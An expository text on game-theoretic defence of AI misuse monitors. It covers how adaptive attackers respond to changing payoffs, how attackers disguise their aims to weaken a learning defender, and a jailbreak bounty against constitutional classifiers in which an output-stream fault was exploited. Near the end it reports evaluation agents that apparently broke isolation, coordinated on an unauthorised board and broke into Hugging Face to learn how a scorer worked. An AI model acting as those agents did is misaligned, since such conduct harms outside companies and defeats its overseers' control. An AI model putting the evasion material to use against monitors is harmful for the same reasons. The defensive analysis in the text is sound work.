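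The attackers' equilibrium strategy also changes, from splitting evenly between the routes to using A only a third of the time, even though A has become the more valuable target. After this shift, a defender who judged what attackers want by counting attacks on each route would wrongly conclude that they value A less.

Now suppose the payoffs swap halfway through, so that A is worth 2 in the first half and B is worth 2 in the second. If the defender flips a fair coin to decide which attack to tune to, attackers use A in the first half and B in the second, and the defender loses an average of 0.9 per attack throughout. On those same attacks, always tuning to A would have lost 0.2 per attack in the first half and 1.6 in the second, which also averages 0.9, and always tuning to B would have averaged the same. The defender therefore has no regret, but a defender who changed the odds when the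 payoffs changed would have lost only 0.6 per attack.

### When higher payoffs attract more attackers

If success becomes worth 2 on both routes, the fair coin is still the defender's best mixture, and an attack still succeeds 45% of the time. But the number of attacks may rise. Suppose each attempt costs 0.5. When a success is worth 1, an attempt brings in 0.45 on average, which is less than it costs, so attackers motivated by profit stay away. When a success is worth 2, an attempt brings in 0.9 on average, for a profit of 0.4.

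The change is more gradual when attackers' costs differ. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, each considering one attempt, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the value of a success doubles, the number who attack rises from 450 to 900, and the number who succeed rises from about 200 to about 400. If the harm from each success also doubles, total harm is four times as high. The monitor's miss rate stays at 45%, so a defender who tracks only that rate sees no change.

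Halving every attacker's costs would bring in the same 900 attackers, because the decision to attack depends on the ratio of value to cost. If the defender already had the best monitor available, retraining would not help. The defender would have to make attempts more costly or successes less valuable.

### What changes payoffs in AI deployment

Attackers can gain more from a successful attack when the model is more capable. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Someone trying to make such a weapon gains more from a jailbreak when the model knows more, even if the monitor is no easier to beat.

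Automation reduces the cost of each attempt. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. These figures don't measure the cost of getting past a monitor, but automation should make any attack that takes many tries cheaper. If the cost of an attempt in the two-route game falls from 0.5 to 0.05, attacking becomes profitable at the original price of 1.

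Open-weight models, by contrast, reduce the gain from attacking a monitored system. Their developers publish the parameters, so people can run them on their own computers without the developers' monitors. DeepSeek released one in January 2025 and OpenAI released two that August. An attacker who can get part of the desired help from such a model gains only the difference by attacking a monitored one. Suppose a success on either route is worth 2, an attempt costs 0.5, and a free alternative provides help worth 1. The attempt now adds only 0.45 × (2 − 1) on average, less than it costs. Attackers then target the monitored system less, but the harm may occur elsewhere. They may also return when a new monitored model increases the difference in help.

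Bans and identity checks increase the penalty for a failed attack. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would need to provide government-issued identification to access some advanced models, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such a rule makes a banned account harder to replace. But the penalty needed to deter an attack grows with the value of success. If a success is worth 2 instead of 1, the penalty that makes an attempt unprofitable doubles from about 0.82 to about 1.64.

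The mix of attackers can also change while each attacker's payoffs stay the same. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that someone who seemed unable to write working malware without AI had used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Such cheap tools bring in less skilled attackers. Bans may drive away fraudsters and leave a larger share of attackers who care little about cost. These cases are evidence that payoffs change, but none measures how fast.

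| What changes | Effect on attackers' payoffs | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | A success is worth more | The developer, usually also the defender |
| Cheaper automation | An attempt costs less | Mostly outsiders, partly the developer |
| Open-weight models | A success adds less to what is freely available | Mostly other developers |
| Bans and identity checks | A failure or a new account costs more | The defender |
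| A different mix of attackers | The average changes | Both |

The defender can bring some of these changes into the theory by redefining θ. If θ includes the policy on bans as well as the monitor's parameters, a stricter policy is a different θ, and the response map can stay fixed. θ could also include a model release if the company running the monitor also decides on the release. A competitor's release can't be part of θ because the defender does not choose it, and it changes the response to every θ.

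### Regret against a changing benchmark

A stricter measure, dynamic regret, compares the defender's total loss with what the defender would have lost if it had known each round's losses in advance and made the best choice every time.

The two measures can differ widely after a single change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, 2013) give an example in which the loss from choosing x is x² for the first half of the rounds and x² − 2x for the second. The best choice is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed choice is one half, which is not the best choice in any round, and its loss averages a quarter more per round than that of the changing benchmark. An algorithm with no ordinary regret could therefore do this badly however many rounds there are.

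Besbes and colleagues measure change by total variation, V. For each pair of successive rounds, they find the largest change in the loss from any one choice, and V is the sum of these changes over all T rounds. In the two-route game, if a mixture's loss is measured against attackers who respond as well as they can, raising the value of a success on A from 1 to 2 adds 0.8 to V. The largest change is for a defender who always tunes to B, whose loss rises from 0.8 to 1.6.

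Some methods can guarantee that average dynamic regret goes to zero if V grows more slowly than T, but none can if V grows in proportion to T. Payoffs can keep changing under the first condition, either abruptly but ever more rarely, or by ever smaller amounts. The theorem rules out a guarantee when changes of the same size keep coming at the same rate. No method could therefore offer this guarantee if new models kept raising the value of a successful attack at a steady pace. Exponential growth in that value would also eventually break the assumption that losses stay within a fixed range.

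When V grows slowly enough, the defender can use an ordinary no-regret algorithm and restart it at regular intervals, discarding what it learned from old payoffs. If the algorithm's regret over Δ rounds is G(Δ), total dynamic regret is at most

(T/Δ) × G(Δ) + 2ΔV,

with T/Δ rounded up to a whole number of intervals. The first term is the cost of learning again after each restart, and the second is the cost of using one benchmark for a whole interval while payoffs change. A longer interval reduces the first and increases the second.

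Many algorithms have regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For these, the best interval is roughly (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, and average dynamic regret is then roughly the cube root of V/T, the average change per round. Ignoring constants:

| Average change per round | Rounds between restarts | Average dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.008 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.5 |

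The middle row corresponds to one change of 0.8, the size of the re-pricing above, every 100 rounds. Average regret scales with the cube root of V/T, so cutting it to a tenth requires payoffs to change a thousand times more slowly. Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate in general when losses are convex and the defender learns from noisy estimates of their slope. If the losses are strongly convex, the rate improves to the square root of V/T.

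Choosing the interval requires an estimate of V. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a method that achieves nearly the same rate without knowing V in advance, for a defender who sees only the loss from each choice made. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) does not require convex losses, but it still assumes that average change goes to zero. It describes the permitted changes as either infrequent shifts or small adjustments in each period.

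Dynamic regret has two limitations for a defender. Like ordinary regret, it assumes the recorded attacks would have been the same whatever the defender did. When prices swapped halfway, switching the tuning from A to B then would have lost only 0.2 per attack against those recorded attacks. But attackers would have noticed and moved, so the lowest loss the defender could have guaranteed was 0.6 per attack. Dynamic regret also doesn't measure the effect of new attackers. If success becomes worth 2 on both routes, the coin toss is still the best mixture, so a defender who uses it has no regret against each day's best mixture, however many more people attack.

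### Games with changing payoffs

In a changing game, a defender can no longer predict its average loss from low regret. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two phases. In the first phase, neither side gains on average at equilibrium. In the second, one side can guarantee itself a gain of 1. If both players played the equilibrium in every round, that side would gain one half on average. But adding the two payoff tables together and solving the result as one game gives an equilibrium value of zero. A defender who pooled old and new payoffs in this way could wrongly expect no losses.

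Zhang and colleagues developed an algorithm for a player who does not know how fast the payoffs will change. It runs several copies of a learner, about seven for 10,000 rounds, each with a different step size, alongside simple strategies that always play one option. It shifts weight towards those that do well. The player's ordinary regret grows with about the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does and however the payoffs change.

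A guarantee that average losses follow the changing equilibrium value also requires both sides to use the algorithm and to learn after every round what each of their options would have gained. Under those conditions, the gap between average losses and the equilibrium value depends partly on how far the equilibrium strategies move, and payoffs can change a lot without moving them. For example, doubling the value of both routes doesn't change the coin toss, but doubling only A's value moves the defender's probability of choosing A from one half to five sevenths, and the attackers' share on A from one half to one third. If prices always rise and fall together, the average gap can go to zero even when they change in every round. Real attackers have no reason to run the algorithm, so a defender can rely only on the guarantee about ordinary regret.

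Fiez and colleagues studied games whose payoffs repeat on a schedule, as they might with the time of day or the season, while the equilibrium stays the same. They proved that play still cycles as it does in games with fixed payoffs, repeatedly returning close to where it started. They also showed that both conditions matter by constructing games in which play does not return, some with repeating payoffs but a moving equilibrium and others with a fixed equilibrium but payoffs that do not repeat.

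The average strategies in these games can differ from the equilibrium even if the changing payoffs only raise and lower the stakes. In the game where the attacker chooses a and the defender chooses m, continuous play follows a circle around the equilibrium and moves faster when the stakes are higher. Suppose each circle takes a week, with one half taking a day when the stakes are high and the other half taking six days when they are lower. The average position over the week is then well to one side of the equilibrium. A defender who used the average of past odds, which works when payoffs are fixed, would get the wrong odds.

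However, Fiez and colleagues proved that in two-player games of this type, average losses converge to the average of the equilibrium values over one period. Daily and weekly patterns in attacks may fit this model, but a steady rise in what AI systems can do for an attacker does not.

Other research varies the attackers instead of the payoff table. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a defender who divides protection among several targets before attackers choose which to attack. The number of attackers, their types and their intensities (how many targets each attacker hits at once) can all change arbitrarily from round to round. One motivating example is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that can hit more servers as it takes over more machines.

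Each type of attacker in this game has its own payoffs, so the model can represent some payoff changes as changes in the mix of attackers. For example, if one type values route A at 1 and another values it at 2, the regret bound still holds when every attacker switches from the first type to the second. But the defender must know every type's payoffs in advance, and the defender's loss from a successful attack on each target stays fixed. The regret bound also compares the defender with the best fixed strategy, so it has the weakness already seen when prices swapped.

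With K types, at most C attackers in a round and at most F targets each, Chen and colleagues' bound on expected regret when the defender learns each attacker's type and intensity afterwards is

4CF × √(K(F + 1)T).

For 3 types, 10 attackers and 2 targets each, the algorithm guarantees that average regret falls to 1, or 5% of the largest possible loss in a round, after 57,600 rounds. At one round an hour, this would take more than six years, and the list of possible payoffs would have to remain correct throughout. The algorithm may learn faster in practice, but Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the square-root growth rate in general. A second algorithm achieves the same rate when the defender sees only how many attacks each target received, but this assumes the sequence of attackers is fixed before play begins.

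A defender who can predict changes in payoffs can do better. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives an example in which payoffs follow a fixed rule. A player who knew the rule would have only constant regret, but earlier bounds do not take it into account. When players' prediction errors are bounded by a constant, the paper's guarantees match those for games that do not change. A developer knows when it will release its next model and can prepare the monitor beforehand, but it has much less warning of a competitor's release or a new attack tool.

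### Retraining towards a moving target

Repeated retraining can also follow changing payoffs, provided the stable monitor does not move too far between rounds. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, divide incoming data into a part that responds to the monitor and a part that changes for outside reasons. With α as the outside share, the data at time t are

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t,

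where P_t does not depend on the monitor. It could represent innocent users whose habits change with the season. Each date then has its own stable monitor, and retraining always aims at the one for the data just collected.

When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining leaves at most a fraction ρ of the distance to the current stable monitor. The stable monitor then moves by some amount, δ, before the next round. If the old distance was e, the new one is at most ρe + δ. Repeating this brings the distance down to at most

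δ / (1 − ρ).

The deployed monitor eventually stays within 2δ of the moving target when ρ is 0.5, and within 10δ when ρ is 0.9. If the target keeps moving by the same amount each round, the monitor never catches up, but the gap does not keep growing. Lee and Zrnic proved a corresponding bound on how much worse the deployed monitor performs than the stable monitor for each date.

A larger outside share, α, makes retraining easier to stabilise because the effective value of ρ is ρ multiplied by 1 − α. If ρ is 1.2 for the responsive traffic and a quarter of all traffic is unresponsive, the effective value is 0.9. A larger share also makes the target move further whenever the outside traffic changes. Lee and Zrnic saw both effects in simulations based on credit data from 30,000 people, where a larger outside share reduced regret if the outside part stayed fixed and increased it if that part changed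 at random in each round. The target can also move when only the proportions change, as when a new group of attackers arrives but no group changes its behaviour.

Lee and Zrnic keep the responsive part, D(θ), fixed, so their theorem does not directly cover adaptive attackers whose payoffs change. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) lets the whole response change over time and studies how to track the resulting equilibrium points. The argument for the limit δ/(1 − ρ) also applies when the response changes, as long as ρ stays below 1 at every date.

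The stable monitor may still perform poorly. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that aims to follow the best monitor instead. It deploys two slightly different versions at once, each to half the population, and moves towards the one that performs better. For convex losses, their bound guarantees that average regret goes to zero only if the best monitor's total movement grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. This condition can fail even if the best monitor's movement slows over time.

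### How fast the defender has to learn

Together, these results set a condition on relative speed. The defender has to collect data, retrain and deploy before payoffs have moved the best defence very far. For repeated retraining, suppose the stable monitor moves by m each day and a full round of retraining takes d days. The target then moves by md per round, so to keep the deployed monitor within a distance e of it, the defender needs

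d ≤ e(1 − ρ) / m.

If the target moves 0.01 a day and the permitted distance is 0.1, the defender has 5.5 days per round when ρ is 0.45. If attackers' gains double and ρ rises to 0.9, the limit falls to one day, even if the target moves no faster. If ρ is 1 or more, no retraining speed satisfies the condition.

Faster retraining helps only while enough data comes in between updates. In Besbes and colleagues' result, the interval between restarts has to be long enough for the algorithm to learn, but much shorter than T/V, the average number of rounds in which losses change by one unit. If losses change by a full unit before the algorithm has had time to learn, no interval meets both requirements.

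With one deployment a week, Farina and Perdomo's faster method for learning the odds of using each of ten monitors would need payoffs to stay roughly constant for most of a year. That is unlikely if the developer releases a more capable model every few months. Adjusting the odds many times a day would speed up learning, but the defender would have to recognise attacks just as quickly.

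## When the defender does not know the payoffs

Even if attackers' payoffs never change, the defender may not know them, and a small error about them can lead to large losses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that also applies to monitors. A defender can watch only one of two routes, A and B, at a time and chooses between them by a random draw that attackers can't see. An attack always fails on the watched route and always succeeds on the other. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either route, but attackers gain 3 from a success on A and only 1 on B.

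If the defender tosses a fair coin to decide whether to watch A or B, attackers choose A and succeed half the time, so the defender loses an average of 0.5 per attack. A defender who knows the payoffs can do better by watching A slightly less than 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, attackers gain an average of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from A and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 from B, so they have no preference. Just below 75%, they still prefer A, and the defender's average loss is only just above 0.25.

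However, a calculated defence can only be as good as the game used to calculate it, as Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*. This defence works only if the defender has the payoffs right. If a success on A were really worth 2.9, attackers would prefer B, where they succeed about 75% of the time. The defender would then lose about 0.75 per attack, which is worse than the coin toss.

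### When the defender knows the possible attackers

The defender's task is easiest when they know every possible type of attacker and its payoffs, and are unsure only which type will come next. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) proved in *Commitment Without Regrets* that the defender's average regret can then go to zero, even if an adversary chooses the order of the attackers. Their model comes from patrol scheduling, for which the US Coast Guard and the Los Angeles airport police have used similar calculations.

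Suppose the attackers above are A-seekers, and there are also B-seekers, who gain 1 from A and 3 from B. B-seekers switch from A to B once the defender watches A 25% of the time, and A-seekers switch at 75%. Nobody switches between those points, so the defender's average loss changes linearly and is lowest at one end. The defender therefore has only a few mixtures to compare and can learn which is best with multiplicative weights. If 80% of attackers are A-seekers, the best choice is to watch A just under 75% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.35.

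If the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, they can calculate what every candidate mixture would have lost, and the bound on total regret grows with √T over T rounds. If they see only which route the attacker used, they must use some rounds for testing mixtures that the types respond to differently, to estimate how common each type is. The bound then grows with T^(2/3). Cutting the bound on average regret to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds in the first case and 1,000 times as many in the second. With 20 targets and 5 types, and ignoring constants, the bounds guarantee an average regret of 0.1 after about 900,000 rounds if the defender learns the types, and after about 4.6 billion if they see only the routes.

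Balcan, Blum and colleagues also proved that the list of attacker types has to be limited. In their counterexample, each attacker does no harm if the defender's setting falls within a certain interval. Each new attacker's interval is a randomly chosen half of the previous one, so the defender guesses right only half the time. A single setting that lies inside all the intervals would have prevented all the harm. Regret is therefore at least T/2, even though the defender learns every attacker's type.

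Defenders sometimes have hints about who is attacking, such as the age of an account, before they choose a response. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2025) showed that with such hints, the defender's average regret can go to zero only if the possible rules linking hints to attacker types are not too complex.

### When the defender does not know the types

In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) consider it unreasonable to assume that a defender knows what every possible attacker wants. In their model, the defender knows neither the payoffs of each type of attacker nor how common each type is. Each attacker is drawn at random from the same fixed distribution, which is easier for the defender than an order chosen by an adversary.

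Even so, they proved that a defender who sees only attackers' actions cannot be sure of doing nearly as well as the best commitment. The proof uses a large family of games. In each game, there is a small range of mixtures to which every type of attacker responds in the one way that benefits the defender. The ranges in different games do not overlap, and outside its own range each game looks like all the others, so the defender can only try one range after another. The number of ranges grows as 2^(2L), where L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. With 32-bit payoffs, regret is around 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. With 8-bit payoffs, the same formula gives about 65,000 rounds, which would take almost 180 years at one mixture a day.

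The proof constructs worst-case games, and a particular game may be much easier. In the two-route game with only A-seekers, the point at which attackers switch reveals the ratio of their payoffs. A defender could find that point to within one percentage point in seven trials by halving the range of possible values each time. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that learning will fail in practice.

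If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, Bollini and colleagues' algorithm achieves regret that grows roughly with √T. In each stage, the defender estimates how common the types are, works out where each of the more common ones changes its response, and discards clearly inferior mixtures. The next stage does the same with half the margin of error. The defender puts off learning about types that are too rare to study within the current margin. This delay barely affects the average loss when no attack can cause a loss greater than 1, but in practice the rarest attackers may do the most harm.

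A monitoring team gets action feedback from its logs, such as which request got past the classifier or which machine an intruder entered. Type feedback requires attribution, which means working out afterwards that an attack came from, for example, a particular ransomware gang or a student testing the limits. Shared payment details or reused servers can help. The algorithm needs only a label that shows which attacks came from the same type, so the team does not have to know what the attackers wanted.

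| Types of attacker | How attackers arrive | What the defender sees afterwards | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, limited number | Any order | The type | √T |
| Known, limited number | Any order, fixed in advance | Only the target | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited number | Any order | The type | At least T/2 |
| Unknown, limited number | At random | The type | About √T |
| Unknown, limited number | At random | Only the action | Up to order 2^(2L) in the worst case |

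Real teams fall somewhere between the last two rows. The theorems with type feedback assume a correct label after every round, but investigators identify only some attackers, often weeks later. Still, the gap between the two rows is a good reason to fund investigation of attacks as well as detection.

### Attackers who disguise what they want

All these results also assume that attackers respond honestly, by choosing whatever is best for them at the time. In Gan and colleagues' example, an attacker who gains 3 from A pretends to gain only 1, the same as from B. The defender therefore learns to choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin. The attacker can keep attacking A without giving away the pretence, because someone who valued the routes equally might also choose A every time. The attacker now gains 1.5 per attack instead of 0.75, and the defender loses 0.5 instead of 0.25. The defender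 cannot tell from the record whether this attacker really values the routes equally.

The coin toss is the defender's maximin strategy, the mixture that minimizes the largest loss an attack on any route could cause. The defender needs to know only its own losses to calculate this mixture and could have done so before seeing any attacks, so what it learned from the attacker did not help.

Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker who can imitate any type always has a best lie that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. The argument has three steps:

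1. Whatever the attacker pretends to want, the defender chooses a mixture that promises to do at least as well as maximin.
2. The route that the attacker then uses must therefore have at least as much protection as maximin would give it.
3. The attacker can't do better than to attack their favourite route at its maximin level of protection, and a suitable lie achieves exactly that.

If the maximin strategy protects every target some of the time but no target all of the time, every best lie for the attacker has this result. One such lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum, by seeming to want whatever hurts the defender most.

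Disguise therefore removes the benefit of learning but leaves the defender no worse off than maximin, as long as the attacker maintains it. Gan and colleagues leave aside attackers who drop the disguise, because this would alert the defender. But an attacker who needs only one success might not mind alerting the defender. Someone who valued both routes equally could pretend to prefer A until the defender was watching A 75% of the time, then attack B once with a 75% chance of success.

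### Making honesty pay

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a rule fixed in advance that sets the response to each apparent type of attacker. Suppose the defender watches A 50% of the time and B 49% when the attacker seems to value the routes equally. An attacker who is faking that preference now has to attack B, for a gain of about 0.5. It would have gained 0.75 by being honest, so it no longer benefits from this lie.

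The adjustment has to differ by type. If the defender also took one percentage point off B when facing an honest A-seeker, that attacker would switch to B and succeed 76% of the time. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy for a finite list of types. It calculates the ratio of what the defender gets to what they would have got from an honest attacker, and chooses the policy that maximises the lowest ratio across types. This policy gives every type a reason to be honest.

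A second proposed policy, for a defender without a list of attacker types, adds randomness. When an attacker would be indifferent between several targets, the defender can usually steer it towards one by changing the protection slightly. The defender picks that target at random, favouring those where an attack would do less harm. Honest attackers lose nothing, but an attacker that lies about its type can no longer count on getting the target it wants.

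In simulations with randomly generated attacker types, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. The loss was large when the types included a zero-sum attacker for others to imitate, but the best policy recovered much of it. A security team can rarely rule out an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, so the second result is probably more relevant.

Another remedy is to react slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study attackers who give up some gain now to mislead the defender, but who value a gain in the next round at only γ times the same gain today. If the defender waits D rounds before using what an attack revealed, the attacker will sacrifice at most

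γ^D / (1 − γ)

per round, where the largest possible payoff is 1. With γ at 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings this below 0.01, so the attacker's choices are nearly honest. With γ at 0.99, the delay has to exceed 900 rounds.

This delay conflicts with the need to close holes quickly and keep up with changing payoffs. A defender might reasonably close known holes at once and delay only gradual adjustments, such as changes to the odds of random review.

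The danger of disguise also depends on how attackers are organised. When attackers are thousands of unconnected people, each has little reason to give up a gain today so that others will face a weaker monitor next month. A single group running many accounts would benefit from the weaker monitor itself, and it may be patient enough to make the required delay very long.

### Misjudged incentives

Defenders can also misjudge attackers who aren't trying to deceive them. Barth and colleagues give an example in which a starting point leads directly to many targets, all equally hard to defend, but only one contains anything attackers want. A defender who doesn't know which one can only divide the budget equally. With 20 targets, the valuable one gets a twentieth of the budget, so the return on attack is 20 times what it would be if the defender knew which target to protect.

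The reactive defender, who spends only on edges that attackers have used, does much better here. If attackers attack the valuable target first, the whole budget is on the right edge after one attack. An attacker could slow this down with decoys. Because attacks on unused edges cost nothing in this model, the attacker could attack each of the 19 worthless targets once, which would leave the budget evenly divided again. After ten more attacks on the valuable target, about two-thirds of the budget would be back on the right edge.

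In another example, the defender knows the rewards but not how attackers weigh them against costs. The defender has a budget of 9 for two edges and assumes that attackers want the largest profit, meaning gains minus costs. The best defence is then to spend all 9 on one edge, which leaves attackers a profit of 1 on either edge. If each unit spent on an edge costs attackers one unit there, the rewards must be 10 on the defended edge and 1 on the other.

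But if attackers actually want the highest return on what they spend, perhaps because they have little money, the undefended edge gives them an infinite return because attacking it costs nothing. A defender who knew this would spend about 8.2 on the first edge and 0.8 on the second, limiting attackers to a return of about 1.2 on each. Using this allocation against attackers who want profit is a less serious mistake, since it lets them make about 1.8 instead of 1. The reactive defender can use the same rule for both kinds of attacker.

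Estimating payoffs from past attacks can also go wrong. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe experiments in which people played attackers and researchers fitted a model to their choices. The fitted model implied that people were attracted to heavily guarded targets, when they were actually choosing targets with moderate to very low protection. The researchers had assumed that people respond linearly to the chance of meeting a guard, and they then let the model represent people who overweight high chances and underweight low ones. A defender who relied on the original estimates could have concluded that more protection would invite more attacks.

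### Two benchmarks for learning

Barth and colleagues describe a defender who knows nothing about attackers' rewards and sees only their attacks, yet does almost as well as the best fixed defence. Bollini and colleagues proved that no such guarantee is possible for a defender with similar information. The two results are consistent because they compare the defender with different benchmarks.

Barth and colleagues ask how much better a fixed defence would have done against the attacks that actually happened. A given attack brings the attacker the same reward under either defence, so the rewards cancel out. Only the costs differ, and the defender can calculate those. Bollini and colleagues ask how well the defender would have done with the best commitment if attackers had responded to it. Answering that requires knowing how the attackers would have responded, which depends on their payoffs.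 Balcan, Blum and colleagues use the same kind of benchmark, which they describe as competing against the attackers who arrived instead of the targets they chose.

The two-route game shows how far apart the benchmarks can be. Suppose all attackers are A-seekers who respond to the defender's current odds, and the defender uses multiplicative weights with small adjustments. When the defender watches both routes equally, the attackers choose A, so the defender watches A more. Once the share on A passes 75%, the attackers switch to B and the defender shifts back, so the share stays near 75%. An attack on A raises the share as strongly as an attack on B lowers it, so in the long run attackers use the two routes equally often. Attacks on A succeed about 25% of the time and attacks on B about 75%, which gives an average loss of 0.5.

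The recorded attacks were split evenly between the two routes, so any fixed mixture would also have lost 0.5 against them, and the defender has no regret by Barth and colleagues' standard. But a defender who had kept its watch on A just below 75% would have lost about 0.25, because the attackers would have attacked only A. The recorded losses give the defender no reason to stop there, since every attack on A is a reason to watch A more.

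The average loss of 0.5 is again the maximin value. In this game, a no-regret defender can guarantee that value without knowing what attackers want, and knowing their payoffs can reduce the loss by up to 0.25 per attack. If attackers' gains exactly matched the defender's losses, the maximin strategy would be the best commitment, and knowing the payoffs would not help.

### Putting probabilities on attackers' aims

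A defender who can neither learn the payoffs nor accept the maximin strategy can use adversarial risk analysis, which treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. *Adversarial Machine Learning* recommends it because real attackers try to conceal their payoffs. The defender starts with a probability distribution over what attackers might want and believe. For each possible defence, a computer draws many simulated attackers from this distribution and works out each one's best response. These responses give the probability of each attack under each defence, and the defender picks the defence with the best expected outcome.

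In the two-route game, suppose the defender thinks that a success on A is worth between 2 and 4 times as much to attackers as a success on B, with every value in that range equally likely. If the defender used the average value of 3, they would watch A 75% of the time. Half of the possible attackers would then choose B, and the expected loss would be 0.5, no better than choosing which route to watch by coin toss. The best choice given the whole range is to watch A about 67% of the time. All the possible attackers then choose A, for an expected loss of about 0.33. The defender catches a smaller share of attacks on A than they would by watching it 75% of the time, but keeps attackers from switching to B.

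Gan and colleagues point out that attackers can't manipulate this sort of defence when it does not learn from their behaviour, although it is weaker than one based on the true payoffs.

The main objection is that the defender has to supply the probabilities but knows least about attackers who have never been caught, so the simulation turns a guess about them into a precise-looking answer. The problem is harder when attackers can't see the defence before they act, because their choice then depends on what they expect the defender to do. The defender then needs probabilities for those expectations, which depend on what attackers think the defender believes about them, and so on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* proposes stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a distribution there that favours no possibility. This makes the calculation possible, but that distribution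 is still a guess.

A released monitor mostly avoids this chain of beliefs, because attackers can test it before they commit to an attack. But the defender can still fail to think of some of the attackers' aims. If the distribution gives an aim zero probability, updating by Bayes' rule will never raise that probability, whatever evidence comes later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be acting mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked,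 and less to steal the answers.

Few payoff models would have included this aim. A company that stores other people's models and data would more likely have planned for thieves, saboteurs and perhaps people cheating on a test. It is also hard to say what the agents would have lost by failing, since the threat of a ban or prosecution may mean nothing to them. METR's word "seemed" also matters, because even a detailed record of an agent's reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour.

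The investigation supplied something close to type feedback, but more than six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended. METR could also study the agents' reasoning, evidence that human intruders seldom leave.

Hugging Face could have calculated a maximin defence without knowing what the attackers wanted, because that defence depends only on what the company stood to lose from each kind of break-in. But maximin limits the expected loss per attack and does not predict how many attacks will come. A defender who left the attackers' aim out of the model would have had no reason to prepare for hundreds of attackers at once.

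## Evidence from misuse classifiers for language models

Most published tests of misuse classifiers let only the attacker or only the defender adapt. In some, people attack a monitor that its developer leaves unchanged, which shows how long the monitor withstands attack. In others, researchers update a monitor against attacks collected beforehand, which shows how quickly a defender can catch up. To find out whether a defender keeps pace, researchers would have to let attackers respond to each update over many rounds.

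### Training a monitor from written rules

In the theory of retraining, the defender learns from the attacks that arrive. Anthropic starts earlier, with a written list of rules that it calls a constitution. The rules describe what the monitor should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns the rules into training data:

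1. A language model without training in refusal writes requests in every category, allowed and forbidden, and then answers them.
2. Language models translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents further attacks.
4. The developers add harmless examples and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

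If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for real attacks to accumulate. One classifier reads the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a two-month bounty programme. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

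None of the 113 reports that participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

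These attackers could adapt because they knew how the system was built, saw what it blocked, and could usually revise a report once after learning which answers had counted. They had also partly learned to satisfy the automated grader, so Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Its record shows that a monitor can withstand months of human attacks if its developer accepts this many false alarms, which no company running a public service could do.

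One report looked like a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a fault outside the classifiers. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Models of the contest between attackers and monitors usually leave out such faults, but an attacker can exploit them just as well as a classifier's mistakes.

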